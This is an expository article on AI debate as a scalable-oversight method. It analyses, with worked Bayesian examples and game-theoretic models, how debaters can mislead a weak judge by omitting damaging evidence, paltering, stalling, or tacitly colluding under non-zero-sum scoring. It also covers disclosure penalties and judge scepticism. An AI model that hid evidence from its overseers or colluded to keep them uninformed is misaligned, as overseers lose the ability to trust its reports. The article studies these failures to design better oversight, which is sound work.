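# Can AI debaters be rewarded for disclosing evidence that hurts their case?

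## What a debate rewards and what debaters may leave out

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks their work. Two models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and says how likely each answer is to be correct. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method to help with what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of giving useful feedback on work that the overseer cannot evaluate unaided.

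A debater's score rises with the judge's belief in its answer. This gives each debater a motive to expose flaws in its opponent's case, which the method relies on, but also a motive to keep quiet about flaws in its own.

### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss.

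Irving and colleagues illustrate the debate game with the choice of a holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The judge can begin with no knowledge of passports because each debater supplies the facts that hurt the other's case.

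The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues rests on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They hope that, if this is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. But when a debater leaves out a fact, the opponent has no statement to refute and must instead know the missing fact and volunteer it.

The game also isn't meant to produce a complete account. In the holiday debate, nobody lists every consideration (Bali's beaches, Alaska's mild summers, the case for Hawaii). Strong players follow a single line of argument through the large tree of possible ones, which keeps the debate short enough for a weak judge. This works well for questions that one decisive point can settle. Irving and colleagues were less sure about questions whose answer depends on adding up several pieces of evidence. They suggested that one debater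 summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but left open whether this gives the right outcome in general.

They also considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but thought this would make matters worse. Debaters are useful checks on each other because they compete. With a shared reward and no independent test of honesty, they could settle on lies that are consistent with each other.

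### Why a weak judge needs help, and what consultancy offers

People can demonstrate some tasks to a model. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise a good performance. In still harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the supervisor to find, so someone has to point them out, and perhaps someone else has to point out the flaws in that criticism.

Experimenters usually imitate this gap by giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had debaters read science-fiction stories averaging about 27,700 characters. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software certified as verbatim. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, so a round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. Debaters had to leave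 out most of the text, so it mattered which parts the judge never saw.

The same study introduced the standard comparison, consultancy. A single model or person, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is correct half the time. The judge asks questions, and there is no opponent. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method that rewards a model according to people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true answers from plausible ones, that method trains models to sound truthful. Ordinary chatbot use is similar. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

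In consultancy, the judge alone has to draw out facts that hurt the consultant's case, by thinking of the right question about a text they have never read. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that misled their judges, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant. This happened even though human consultants quoted more new text per round than two human debaters combined (402 characters against 362).

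Consultancy can be an unfairly weak baseline, though. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object to making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse, and prefer open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. Adding an opponent seems to help mainly when that answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that weak judges did slightly better with open consultancy than with open debate when the arguing model had chosen the right answer, and much worse when it had chosen the wrong one.

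### What counts as an omission

Suppose a company has to decide whether to install a software patch. Alice argues that the patch is safe and Bob argues that it is not. The judge cannot read the code. The patch passed two tests and failed a third, which Alice knows about.

The failed test is damaging evidence, meaning true, relevant information that would lower the judge's belief in the debater's own answer. A debater who knows of damaging evidence and does not state it commits an omission. Alice does this if she presents only the two good results, even though nothing she says is false.

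If Alice says instead that the patch passed every test, she lies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so "lies of omission" are not lies. Some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying, but this makes lying the same thing as intentional deception. The narrower usage is more practical in a debate, because a judge who punishes falsehoods can check a false statement against the test log but has no statement to check when Alice stays silent.

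If nobody told Alice about the third test, her claim that the patch passed every test is false, but it is neither a lie nor an omission. Counting omissions therefore requires establishing what the debater knew. This is easy when the experimenter has put the fact in the debater's instructions, but hard when the fact may or may not be in its training data.

Misleading framing is the hardest related behaviour to distinguish from omission. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week. She truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, although she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a reply a palter. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) separates fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which means true statements that mislead through emphasis or implication.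 Yet it lists selective evidence under distortion, and selecting evidence means omitting the rest. A rough test is to imagine adding the missing fact to the transcript. If that corrects the judge's impression, the omission was what misled the judge. Slanted framing can still mislead after the fact is added, as when Alice reports the failure in half a sentence between two paragraphs of praise.

Researchers have measured omission much less than falsehood. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only 18% test for omission, because the designer of an omission test must specify what the model should have said. The accuracy of verdicts is a poor substitute for these tests. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict still leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them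 and in what order.

### Evidence that both debaters know, and evidence that only one knows

If both debaters can read the log of the failed test, Alice gains little from silence alone, because Bob can reveal the result and his score gives him a strong reason to. If Alice ran the test privately, Bob can at most suspect that it exists.

In the best-known experiments, both debaters see the same evidence. Both had the whole story in the study by Michael and colleagues, and both saw the whole picture in a small image experiment by Irving and colleagues. Success in these experiments is weak evidence about cases where only one side has the decisive fact. Some recent evidence on such cases comes from cooperating models with private clues. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) reports that reasoning models tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence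 pointing their team to the correct answer.

Evidence, whether shared or private, may also be verifiable: a debater can withhold it but cannot fake it, because the judge can check it once it is revealed. Certified quotations are verifiable, as were the single pixels that debaters revealed in the image experiment. Irving and colleagues thought verifiability was essential, since nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. All three test results in the patch example are verifiable.

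### What the omission is worth to Alice

Suppose each debater's reward is the probability the judge finally gives its answer, and the judge starts at even odds. Each favourable result is three times as likely if the patch is safe as if it is unsafe. The third test fails with probability 0.05 if the patch is safe and 0.90 if it is unsafe. We also assume that the results are independent given whether the patch is safe.

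Bayes' rule is simplest in odds. The judge multiplies the odds that the patch is safe by the likelihood ratio of each result, that is, its probability if the patch is safe divided by its probability if it is not:

- Two favourable results: 1 × 3 × 3 = 9, or odds of 9 to 1. The probability that the patch is safe is 9/10 = 0.90.
- The failed test: 0.05/0.90 = 1/18. The odds fall to 9 × 1/18 = 1/2, or 1 to 2, and the probability to 1/3, about 0.33.

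| Evidence the judge has seen | Odds, safe to unsafe | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two favourable results | 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Two favourable results and the failed test | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Leaving out the failed test therefore raises Alice's reward by 0.90 − 0.33 = 0.57. This assumes that Bob doesn't mention the test and that the judge is a face-value judge, one who weighs the evidence presented as if nobody had selected it. The two debaters' rewards always add up to 1, so Bob loses whatever Alice gains by omitting the test. Subtracting one half from each reward makes the game strictly zero-sum.

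The way debaters are rewarded affects how tempted they are to withhold evidence. If the judge names the likelier answer and the winner takes a prize of 1, Alice would lose the whole prize by disclosing the failed test. Milder evidence, a third as likely if the patch is safe as if it is unsafe, would lower the judge's probability from 0.90 to 0.75. By disclosing it, she would lose 0.15 under the graded reward and nothing under winner-takes-all. Irving and colleagues saw an advantage in graded scores, because a debater who is losing a winner-takes-all contest has reason to gamble, possibly by misleading the judge. Michael and colleagues scored their debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability. With that scoring, disclosing the failed test would lose Alice about 1.4 points and gain Bob about 2.7, so the two would still be rivals but the game would no longer be zero-sum.

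Alice could still gain by hiding evidence if she chose her own side, as Irving and colleagues let debaters do so that nobody has to defend a falsehood. If she argued that the patch is unsafe, showed the failed test and hid the two good results, a face-value judge would reach odds of 18 to 1 against the patch. She would earn about 0.95, although the full evidence supports only 0.67.

### How a score can act on a model

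The 0.57 in the reward rule can affect a model's behaviour through training. The developer runs many debates, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) so that high-scoring statements become more likely. The model doesn't need to know about the score. If drafts that skip the failed test keep scoring higher, training makes the model more likely to skip it. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate*, presents debate as a way to get a training signal.

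A score can also be stated as a rule in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Alice is told that she will earn the judge's final probability, but she isn't rewarded the way a model is in training. The rule matters only if the model responds to it, and it may not, as with any other instruction. The human debaters in the New York study had a leaderboard and presumably some pride to motivate them, but a model may ignore the same rule. Kenton and colleagues, who prompted models to play the roles without training them, warn that such results are weak evidence about debate as a training method. Julian Michael similarly said in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that researchers had shown that debate can make supervisors more accurate, but not that it can train models to be truthful.

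A selection step also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it does not depend on how the model responds to the rule. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N drafts and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, drew up to 16 drafts and had another model pick the most persuasive. This kind of selection can turn an occasional omission into a regular one. Suppose that each of Alice's drafts has an independent one-in-five chance of omitting the failed test, and that the scorer always prefers a draft that omits it. With 16 drafts, the judge would read a draft without the failed test about 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). A scorer that favours disclosure can instead select a draft that mentions the test, provided that at least one does.

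## The opponent as the source of damaging evidence

If Alice stays silent about the failed test, Bob can report it and gain the 0.57 that she loses. More generally, when the two rewards always add up to 1, any fact that would move the judge's final belief moves it towards one debater's answer, and that debater gains if the judge sees it.

The argument also applies to debaters who meet repeatedly. Two lawyers who face each other every week might settle into a truce in which each overlooks the other's weak points. Irving and colleagues argue that repeated play does not change the best strategy when the scoring is zero-sum, because whatever one debater gains from a truce, the other loses. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, warn that this protection disappears when the scoring is not zero-sum, and debaters may then agree, "I won't tell on you if you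 don't tell on me."

The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used has this weakness, at least in theory. If both debaters say nothing useful and the judge stays at even odds, each scores −1. If the judge learns all three test results, Alice scores about −1.58 and Bob about −0.58, which averages −1.08. Two debaters who each expected to get the losing side half the time would therefore score slightly higher on average by keeping the judge ignorant.

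Zero-sum scoring gives Bob a motive to report the failed test, but he also has to know about it and have a statement left in which to report it, and the report has to sway the judge. In a mathematical model by Kovařík and Carey, both debaters know everything, yet debate can still fail because the debaters run out of statements or because no single fact sways the judge.

### A model in which debaters can only reveal true facts

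Kovařík and Carey call the model feature debate. The world is an endless list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. One feature might be a test result, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The question is what value some function f of the features has, also between 0 and 1. For example, f might represent whether the patch is safe. Both debaters see every feature, while the judge sees none at first but knows how probable each possible world is.

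The debate then runs as follows:

1. The debaters simultaneously state their answers, a₁ and a₂.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, without repeats, until each has revealed N. Chance decides who starts.
3. The judge has now seen 2N features and forms a final belief, f̂, which is the average value of f over all the worlds that fit them.
4. Debater 1 receives |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that amount.

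A debater therefore does well when its own answer is close to the judge's final belief and its opponent's answer is far away.

Debaters in this model never lie. Kovařík and Carey justify this by letting the judge check one feature per debate. If the opponent can point out a false claim and the judge can check and punish it, lying is a mistake. Debaters can then mislead only by choosing what to reveal, so the model is well suited to studying omission. The judge takes what they reveal at face value.

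If Alice has given the higher answer, she reveals whatever raises f̂, and Bob reveals whatever lowers it. Speaking second is never a disadvantage here, so under perfect play f̂ ends at least as high when the debater pushing it up goes second as when that debater goes first. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers to give are exactly those between these two final values. This result doesn't depend on the true value f(w). Debaters do best by predicting what the judge will end up believing, and the debate finds the truth only if perfect play leads the judge to it.

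### How many statements the truth needs

With perfect play, the judge reaches the truth if the question depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them in its own N turns, whatever the other does. Since neither can keep the judge from the truth, both answer truthfully from the start.

If the patch's safety depends only on the three test results and each debater has three statements, Bob can show the judge all three results, so Alice gains nothing by leaving out the failed test. The guarantee requires only one debater willing to reveal everything. Under zero-sum scoring, one debater always has a reason to do this when the judge is far from the truth.

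With N + 1 relevant features, the guarantee fails. Kovařík and Carey show that the error can then reach 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and that for some questions it averages one half over all worlds. Together, the two debaters can make 2N statements, which is enough to reveal all N + 1 features whenever N is at least 1. But the debater arguing for the truth can make only N statements, and its opponent has no reason to reveal the remaining feature.

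These results describe the worst case, and many questions are easier. In the image experiment by Irving and colleagues, a simple classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When competing debaters chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A digit has far more than six pixels, but a few well-chosen ones can rule out most of the alternatives.

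### Three questions that defeat an honest debater

Suppose the patch is safe only if it passes ten separate checks, and it passes all ten. The judge gives the patch an even chance of passing each check, and each debater can make five statements. Alice reveals five passes. Bob reveals five facts that have nothing to do with safety, such as the colour of a menu. The judge now puts the probability that the patch also passed the other five checks at (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

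Bob knows that the remaining checks passed, which damages his case, and he wins by not mentioning it. Alice wants to reveal the passes but has no statements left. If a single check had failed, Bob could have settled the matter with one truthful statement. Alice needs ten statements to prove her case, while Bob only has to avoid helping her. In the full model, where debaters choose their own answers, both would say 1/32 although the truth is 1.

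Kovařík and Carey reach the maximal error of 1 by making the judge even harder to convince. They draw each feature at random from the whole range between 0 and 1 and ask whether N + 1 of them all equal 1. The judge considers this infinitely unlikely until the last feature is revealed, so the judge's belief stays at 0 even when the correct answer is 1.

Exclusive-or works like a hallway light with several switches, where flipping any switch turns the light on or off. The light is on when an odd number of switches are up. A judge who knows the position of every switch but one, and thinks the last equally likely to be up or down, still has no idea whether the light is on.

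If there are N + 1 switches, either debater can keep the judge's estimate at one half by refusing to reveal any of them, since the other can reveal only N. The best answer for both debaters is then one half, which is wrong by one half whether the light is on or off. The zero-sum argument is still correct, but it helps little because no single switch is the most useful one to reveal. Each switch matters to the answer, yet revealing it moves the judge only if all the others are already known.

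The judge's belief swings wildly in a variation where switches are nearly always down but happen to be up in this hallway. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is up, the judge is confident that no others are, and the next revelation reverses the verdict, so the debater who speaks last wins.

Kovařík and Carey derive a practical check from this. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth, because the largest possible error under perfect play is at least half the gap between the judge's final beliefs under the two orders. But a small change doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth. In the example with ten safety checks, the judge's final belief is 1/32 whoever speaks first, so reversing the order doesn't reveal the error.

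Bob can stall by truthfully reporting that a security scanner flagged the patch, which makes the judge's confidence drop sharply. Alice knows that the scanner had a fault that day, but she has to use one of her statements to say so. Kovařík and Carey's version has an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which initially cancel out in the judge's estimate. When Bob reveals the problem, the estimate drops to 0, and Alice has to reveal the fix to restore it.

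A one-for-one exchange uses up one statement from each side, which already hurts the side that needs more of them. Bob can do more damage by raising a problem that takes several facts to explain away and omitting the explanation, because each of his statements then uses up several of Alice's. Alice has the explanation and lacks only the time to give it, whereas the honest side facing an obfuscated argument cannot find the flaw in it.

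All three failures can occur when debaters make only true statements and the judge has limited patience. Letting debaters make more statements helps, but a judge who could read everything would have little need for a debate.

### When the evidence adds up

Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. In the patch example, the judge multiplied the odds by a likelihood ratio for each test. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each fact shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, regardless of what else the judge has seen.

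Kovařík and Carey sort the facts into those that favour one answer, those that favour the other, and those that are irrelevant. Each debater does best by revealing the N strongest facts on its own side. The order of speaking no longer matters, and there is a single best answer for both debaters to give:

judge's final log-odds = prior log-odds + Alice's N strongest facts − Bob's N strongest facts

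The correct log-odds would use every fact. The error that remains is therefore the difference between what the two sides left unrevealed:

correct log-odds − judge's final log-odds = Alice's unrevealed evidence − Bob's unrevealed evidence

If each debater gets one statement, Alice shows one good result, which multiplies the odds that the patch is safe by 3, and Bob shows the failed test, which divides them by 18. The odds are then 1 to 6, a probability of 0.14. The full evidence gives 0.33, and the judge's estimate is too low only because Alice had no room for the other good result. If each debater gets two statements, the judge sees all three results, Bob fills his spare turn with something irrelevant, and the judge reaches 0.33.

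A debate of this kind can leave out a lot of evidence and still reach the right answer, provided that the two sides omit about equally strong evidence. It goes wrong when one side has a few strong facts and the other has many weak ones. Suppose Alice has 20 small reassuring results, each of which multiplies the odds that the patch is safe by 1.5, and Bob has one failed test, which divides them by 18. All the evidence together gives odds of about 185 to 1 that the patch is safe. With three statements each, the judge hears 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 in favour and 18 against, and puts the probability at 0.16, even though neither debater did anything wrong. Irving and colleagues were unsure about this sort of question, where the answer depends on adding up evidence.

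The model also implies a rough limit on how much the unrevealed facts could change the judge's odds. If both debaters reveal their strongest facts first, no unrevealed fact can be stronger than the last one its side revealed. Suppose at most 20 facts bear on the question, the debaters have revealed 10, and the last fact from each side changed the odds by a factor of 1.2. The other 10 could change the odds by a factor of at most 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, which could overturn a close verdict but not a confident one. The limit fails if a debater plays badly or saves a strong fact for later, and a judge may have no way to tell.

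Kovařík and Carey prove a similar result for statements that reveal only part of a feature, such as the city someone lives in but not the street. If the features can be listed so that the first changes the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, and so on, then the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. After 16 rounds this is L/16. Omissions are tolerable here because features far down the list can change the answer only slightly, but for most real questions nobody can supply such a list in advance.

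### What the risk of exposure is worth to Alice

In feature debate, Bob knows everything that Alice knows. Suppose instead that he might not know about the failed test, or might not think to mention it. Let q, the exposure probability, be the chance that he or the judge reveals what Alice omitted.

If Alice stays silent, she earns 0.90 when nobody exposes the test and 0.33 when somebody does. On average she earns

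0.90 × (1 − q) + 0.33 × q = 0.90 − 0.57q.

If Alice confesses, she earns 0.33 for certain. Silence earns her more for every value of q, except when exposure is certain, where it earns the same. This is because a face-value judge reaches the same belief whether Alice or Bob reports the failure, so being caught leaves her no worse off than confessing.

An opponent can therefore get the evidence to the judge without giving Alice any reason to disclose it herself. Her lack of incentive matters most when she ran the test privately, because q may then be close to zero and the judge can learn of the test only from her. If Bob knows about the test and is sure to report it, the judge learns of it anyway.

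A limit on statements gives Alice another reason to stay silent. If she discloses damaging evidence, she uses a turn that could have gone to a result that helps her case. She would rather Bob used one of his turns to raise it, even if she is sure that he will.

To make confession strictly better, being caught has to cost something extra. Let d be a penalty that Alice pays if someone exposes her omission, on top of the damage from the evidence itself. Silence now earns 0.90 − (0.57 + d)q, and confession pays better once

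q > 0.57 / (0.57 + d).

With d = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.74.

| Exposure probability | Silence, no penalty | Silence, penalty of 0.2 | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

A penalty equal to the gain from hiding the test, 0.57, lowers the threshold to one half. If the probability of exposure is only 0.1, the penalty would have to exceed 5.1, nine times Alice's gain. Penalties can make up for a somewhat unreliable opponent, but they do little when the evidence is almost never exposed. The threshold also rises with the gain from hiding, so the most damaging evidence is the hardest to get a debater to disclose.

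How the judge imposes the penalty also matters. The judge could trust Alice's answer less, but her reward is the judge's probability, which cannot fall below zero, so she can lose at most the remaining 0.33. Even this maximum penalty would lower the threshold only to about 0.63. It would also make the verdict worse, because the patch still has a one-in-three chance of being safe however badly Alice has behaved. Subtracting points separately avoids both problems. If the debate is to stay zero-sum, Bob has to receive the points she loses, which gives him more reason to look for omissions and also to allege them falsely.

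### Does confessing first soften the blow?

The calculation assumes the judge reacts to the failed test the same way no matter who reports it. Trial lawyers disagree about whether juries do. Some volunteer a client's bad facts early and explain them, while others bury them in the middle of a favourable story. Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone volunteers a damaging fact before the other side can raise it.

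If confessing first works on debate judges, Alice has a reason to do it even without a penalty for silence. Suppose it leaves the judge's probability higher by s than if Bob had reported the failure. Confessing then beats silence when s is greater than 0.57 × (1 − q), where q is the probability that Bob exposes the failure. With s = 0.1, q has to be more than about 82%.

Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, ran two mock trials. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault case. One version left out a damaging fact, in another the prosecutor raised it, and in the third the defence lawyer raised it before the prosecutor repeated it. Struthers and McMinn (2012), in *The Effects of Thunder, Stereotyping, and Cognitive Load on Impression Formation*, describe the fact as two earlier convictions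 for the same crime. In the second trial, 148 students heard a negligence suit over asbestos exposure, in which either the opposing lawyer or the witness himself raised the damaging fact, a history of smoking.

In both trials, the bad fact did significantly less harm when the side it hurt brought it up first. Williams and colleagues' analysis of the intermediate steps suggested that jurors found that side more credible and that this affected their verdicts.

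The comparison with the version that left out the fact matters for Alice. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, reviewed the experiments and found the same ranking in courtroom and political settings. Speakers persuade best when nobody mentions the bad fact, less well when they confess it, and worst when someone else reveals it. Alice's rewards follow this order, at 0.90, 0.33 plus s, and 0.33. Stealing thunder therefore gives her a reason to confess a fact that would probably come out anyway.

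The benefit also looks small. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, pooled six experiments with 1,573 undergraduates, most in Canada and the rest in Spain. Participants read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor whose poor care had harmed a patient, and learned of it either from the man himself or from a third party. Confessing raised his perceived trustworthiness (r = 0.13), credibility (r = 0.09) and expertise (r = 0.08). A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings. These are also ratings of a person's reputation, and the effect may not carry over to a verdict about the facts.

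In the same experiments, the man seemed even more trustworthy when he explained why he had decided to confess, although he added nothing about the offence. If judges of AI debates respond similarly, a debater could earn credit by talking about its candour instead of disclosing more.

Other attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. Kotowski reports an unpublished 1996 study by Zablocki in which 70% of participants agreed to a date with someone who confessed to a sexually transmitted disease, compared with 50% when they found out another way and 60% when they never found out. Those figures would make confessing better than even keeping the secret. But Struthers and McMinn note that the sample was small and the differences were not statistically significant, and they describe two other dating studies that also found no significant benefit from confessing. Kotowski's own experiment,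 which used courtroom, interpersonal and romantic scenarios, did not support its hypotheses either.

*How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* (Howard, Brewer and Williams, 2006) varied how easily mock jurors could follow the case. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts when jurors could process the case only superficially, but not when they could think it through. The jurors who processed it superficially seemed to use the speaker's credibility as a shortcut. A debate judge may often have the same difficulty, being weaker than the debaters by design. But the more clearly a debate presents the issue, the less Alice should gain from disclosing damaging evidence first.

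*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that stealing thunder, or disclosing a damaging fact before the opponent does, worked even when the lawyer did not play down the fact, and whether or not the other side later mentioned it. But it stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to the jurors. In a debate, Bob has a strong incentive to point it out to the judge, and doing so takes him one sentence. He makes exposure likely, but he is also best placed to take away Alice's reward for disclosing first.

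A designer should probably not regret the loss. Dolnik and colleagues found that jurors who heard the confession reinterpreted the evidence itself as less damaging. Someone who confesses may deserve more trust on claims that nobody can check, but the failed test can be checked, and it is just as bad for the patch whoever reports it. If the evidence supports 0.33 and a judge settles on 0.43 because Alice was frank, the judge has rewarded her disclosure with a less accurate verdict.

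## What a judge can infer from silence

A face-value judge gives Alice 0.90 when she shows two good results and leaves out the third. A judge who knew about the third test might wonder why she hadn't mentioned it. If Alice would certainly have shown a pass, her silence means that the test failed, so she gains nothing by hiding the result.

### How scepticism forces disclosure

Economists worked out this argument for sellers who know more than their customers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can label the box with the exact number, write "at least six", or write nothing. He cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to the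 label.

Suppose every number is equally likely and buyers at first expect an unlabelled box to hold the average, 50 apples. A seller with more than 50 then gains by labelling his box. Once those sellers do so, unlabelled boxes hold 25 apples on average, so sellers with more than 25 label theirs too. The average falls to about 12, then 6, and so on, until only the seller of an empty box has no reason to label it.

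Economists call this process unravelling. From the start, buyers who understand it read a blank label as zero and "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Grossman's buyers don't need any experience with the seller to work this out.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy has opinions that are right on average. Since those opinions are never too low, they can't be too high either, so the buyer forms the same opinion as under full disclosure.

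In the patch example, a sceptical judge reads silence as a failure and settles on 0.33, which is also what Alice gets by confessing, so she is indifferent between silence and confession. Unravelling guarantees that the judge learns the result, but Alice might never state it. If the test had many grades instead of two, she would strictly gain by disclosing any grade except the worst.

The argument needs four conditions:

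- **The evidence is verifiable.** If Alice could forge a passing log, the judge would learn nothing from seeing one.
- **Disclosure is free.** Otherwise Alice might keep quiet about a pass to save a turn.
- **The judge knows what Alice holds.** Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the claim "I have reported everything I know."
- **The judge is sceptical, and Alice expects this.** If she expects a face-value judge, she will hide the failure.

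Disclosure to a weak judge can be difficult even when there is no limit on turns. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would help a patient choose between doctors, but who would have to teach the patient four years of medicine to explain it. Alice may also have excellent evidence that the judge can't follow. If she doesn't present it, the judge can infer little about whether it is favourable.

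When a seller cannot explain a product's quality, Grossman's remedy is a warranty, a promise to pay if the product breaks. Grossman shows that risk-averse buyers would distrust a monopolist who offered less than full coverage. In a debate, Alice could similarly stake part of her score on whether the patch later causes a fault, but someone would have to find out whether it did.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst item shown. If Alice has ten test scores but can show only three, and she shows 95, 92 and 90, the judge concludes that the other seven are at most 90. The judge isn't misled about those seven on average. A face-value judge, like the one in feature debate, would treat the three best scores as a fair sample of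 all ten.

An opposing debater can partly replace the judge's scepticism. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition between informed parties can lead even an unsophisticated decision-maker to the right decision if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Zero-sum scoring makes the debaters' interests opposed, but this helps only if the debater who gains from the truth has the evidence. A sceptical judge doesn't need Bob as an opponent, but does need to know what evidence Alice has.

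### When the judge is unsure whether Alice has the evidence

Suppose Alice may not have seen the third result. She can prove that the test passed if she has the log, but she can't prove that she has never seen the log. Dye (1985) built this problem into a model of corporate disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) explains that someone with bad news can then pretend to have no news.

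Let k be the probability that Alice has seen the result. She shows a pass whenever she has one and hides a failure. She is therefore silent if she hasn't seen the result, which has probability 1 − k, or if she has seen a failure. The test fails with probability 0.05 if the patch is safe and 0.90 if it is unsafe, so

- if the patch is safe, the probability of silence is (1 − k) + 0.05k = 1 − 0.95k;
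- if it is unsafe, the probability of silence is (1 − k) + 0.90k = 1 − 0.10k.

After the two good results, the odds that the patch is safe are 9 to 1. The judge treats silence as another piece of evidence and multiplies by its likelihood ratio:

odds after silence = 9 × (1 − 0.95k) / (1 − 0.10k).

With k = 0.9, this is 9 × 0.145/0.91, or about 1.43, which is a probability of 0.59.

| Probability that Alice has seen the result (k) | Judge's belief after silence | Alice's gain from hiding a failure | Alice's loss if she has not seen the result |
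|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | (cannot happen) |

Alice gains by hiding a failed test whenever k is below 1. Even a small doubt about whether she has the result helps her a lot, because failures are uncommon. At k = 0.9, she lacks the result only 10% of the time, but she has a failure to hide only about 12% of the time, so nearly half of her silences are innocent. The last column shows how much scepticism hurts a debater who really hasn't seen the test. Her evidence supports 0.90, and the more suspicious the judge is, the further below that she ends up.

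Bob's ability to expose Alice also makes the judge less sceptical of silence. Suppose k is 0.9 and Bob reveals a hidden failure half the time. If neither debater mentions the test, Bob's silence is mildly reassuring, and the judge's belief rises from 0.59 to 0.69. Alice then earns 0.51 on average by hiding a failure, which is less than the 0.59 she would earn without Bob but still well above the 0.33 she would earn by confessing.

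A judge weaker than the debater will rarely know k. To estimate it, the judge has to know that the test exists and how likely Alice is to have seen the result. A judge that has never heard of the test won't notice that Alice left it out. If the evidence is a fact that Alice may have picked up in training, even her developer may be unable to tell whether she knows it. A judge that assumes k is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 answers 0.83 instead of 0.59, and one that assumes 0.9 when it is really 0.5 is too harsh by the same amount.

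A judge that doesn't know k can't make up for it by being generally suspicious. Suppose the judge thinks of four independent tests like the third one, gives Alice a 50% chance of having seen each result, and hears nothing about any of them. Its belief falls from 0.90 to 0.46. If Alice had seen four passes but had no turns left to show them, her silence would have meant nothing, and the verdict would depend on how many tests the judge had thought of.

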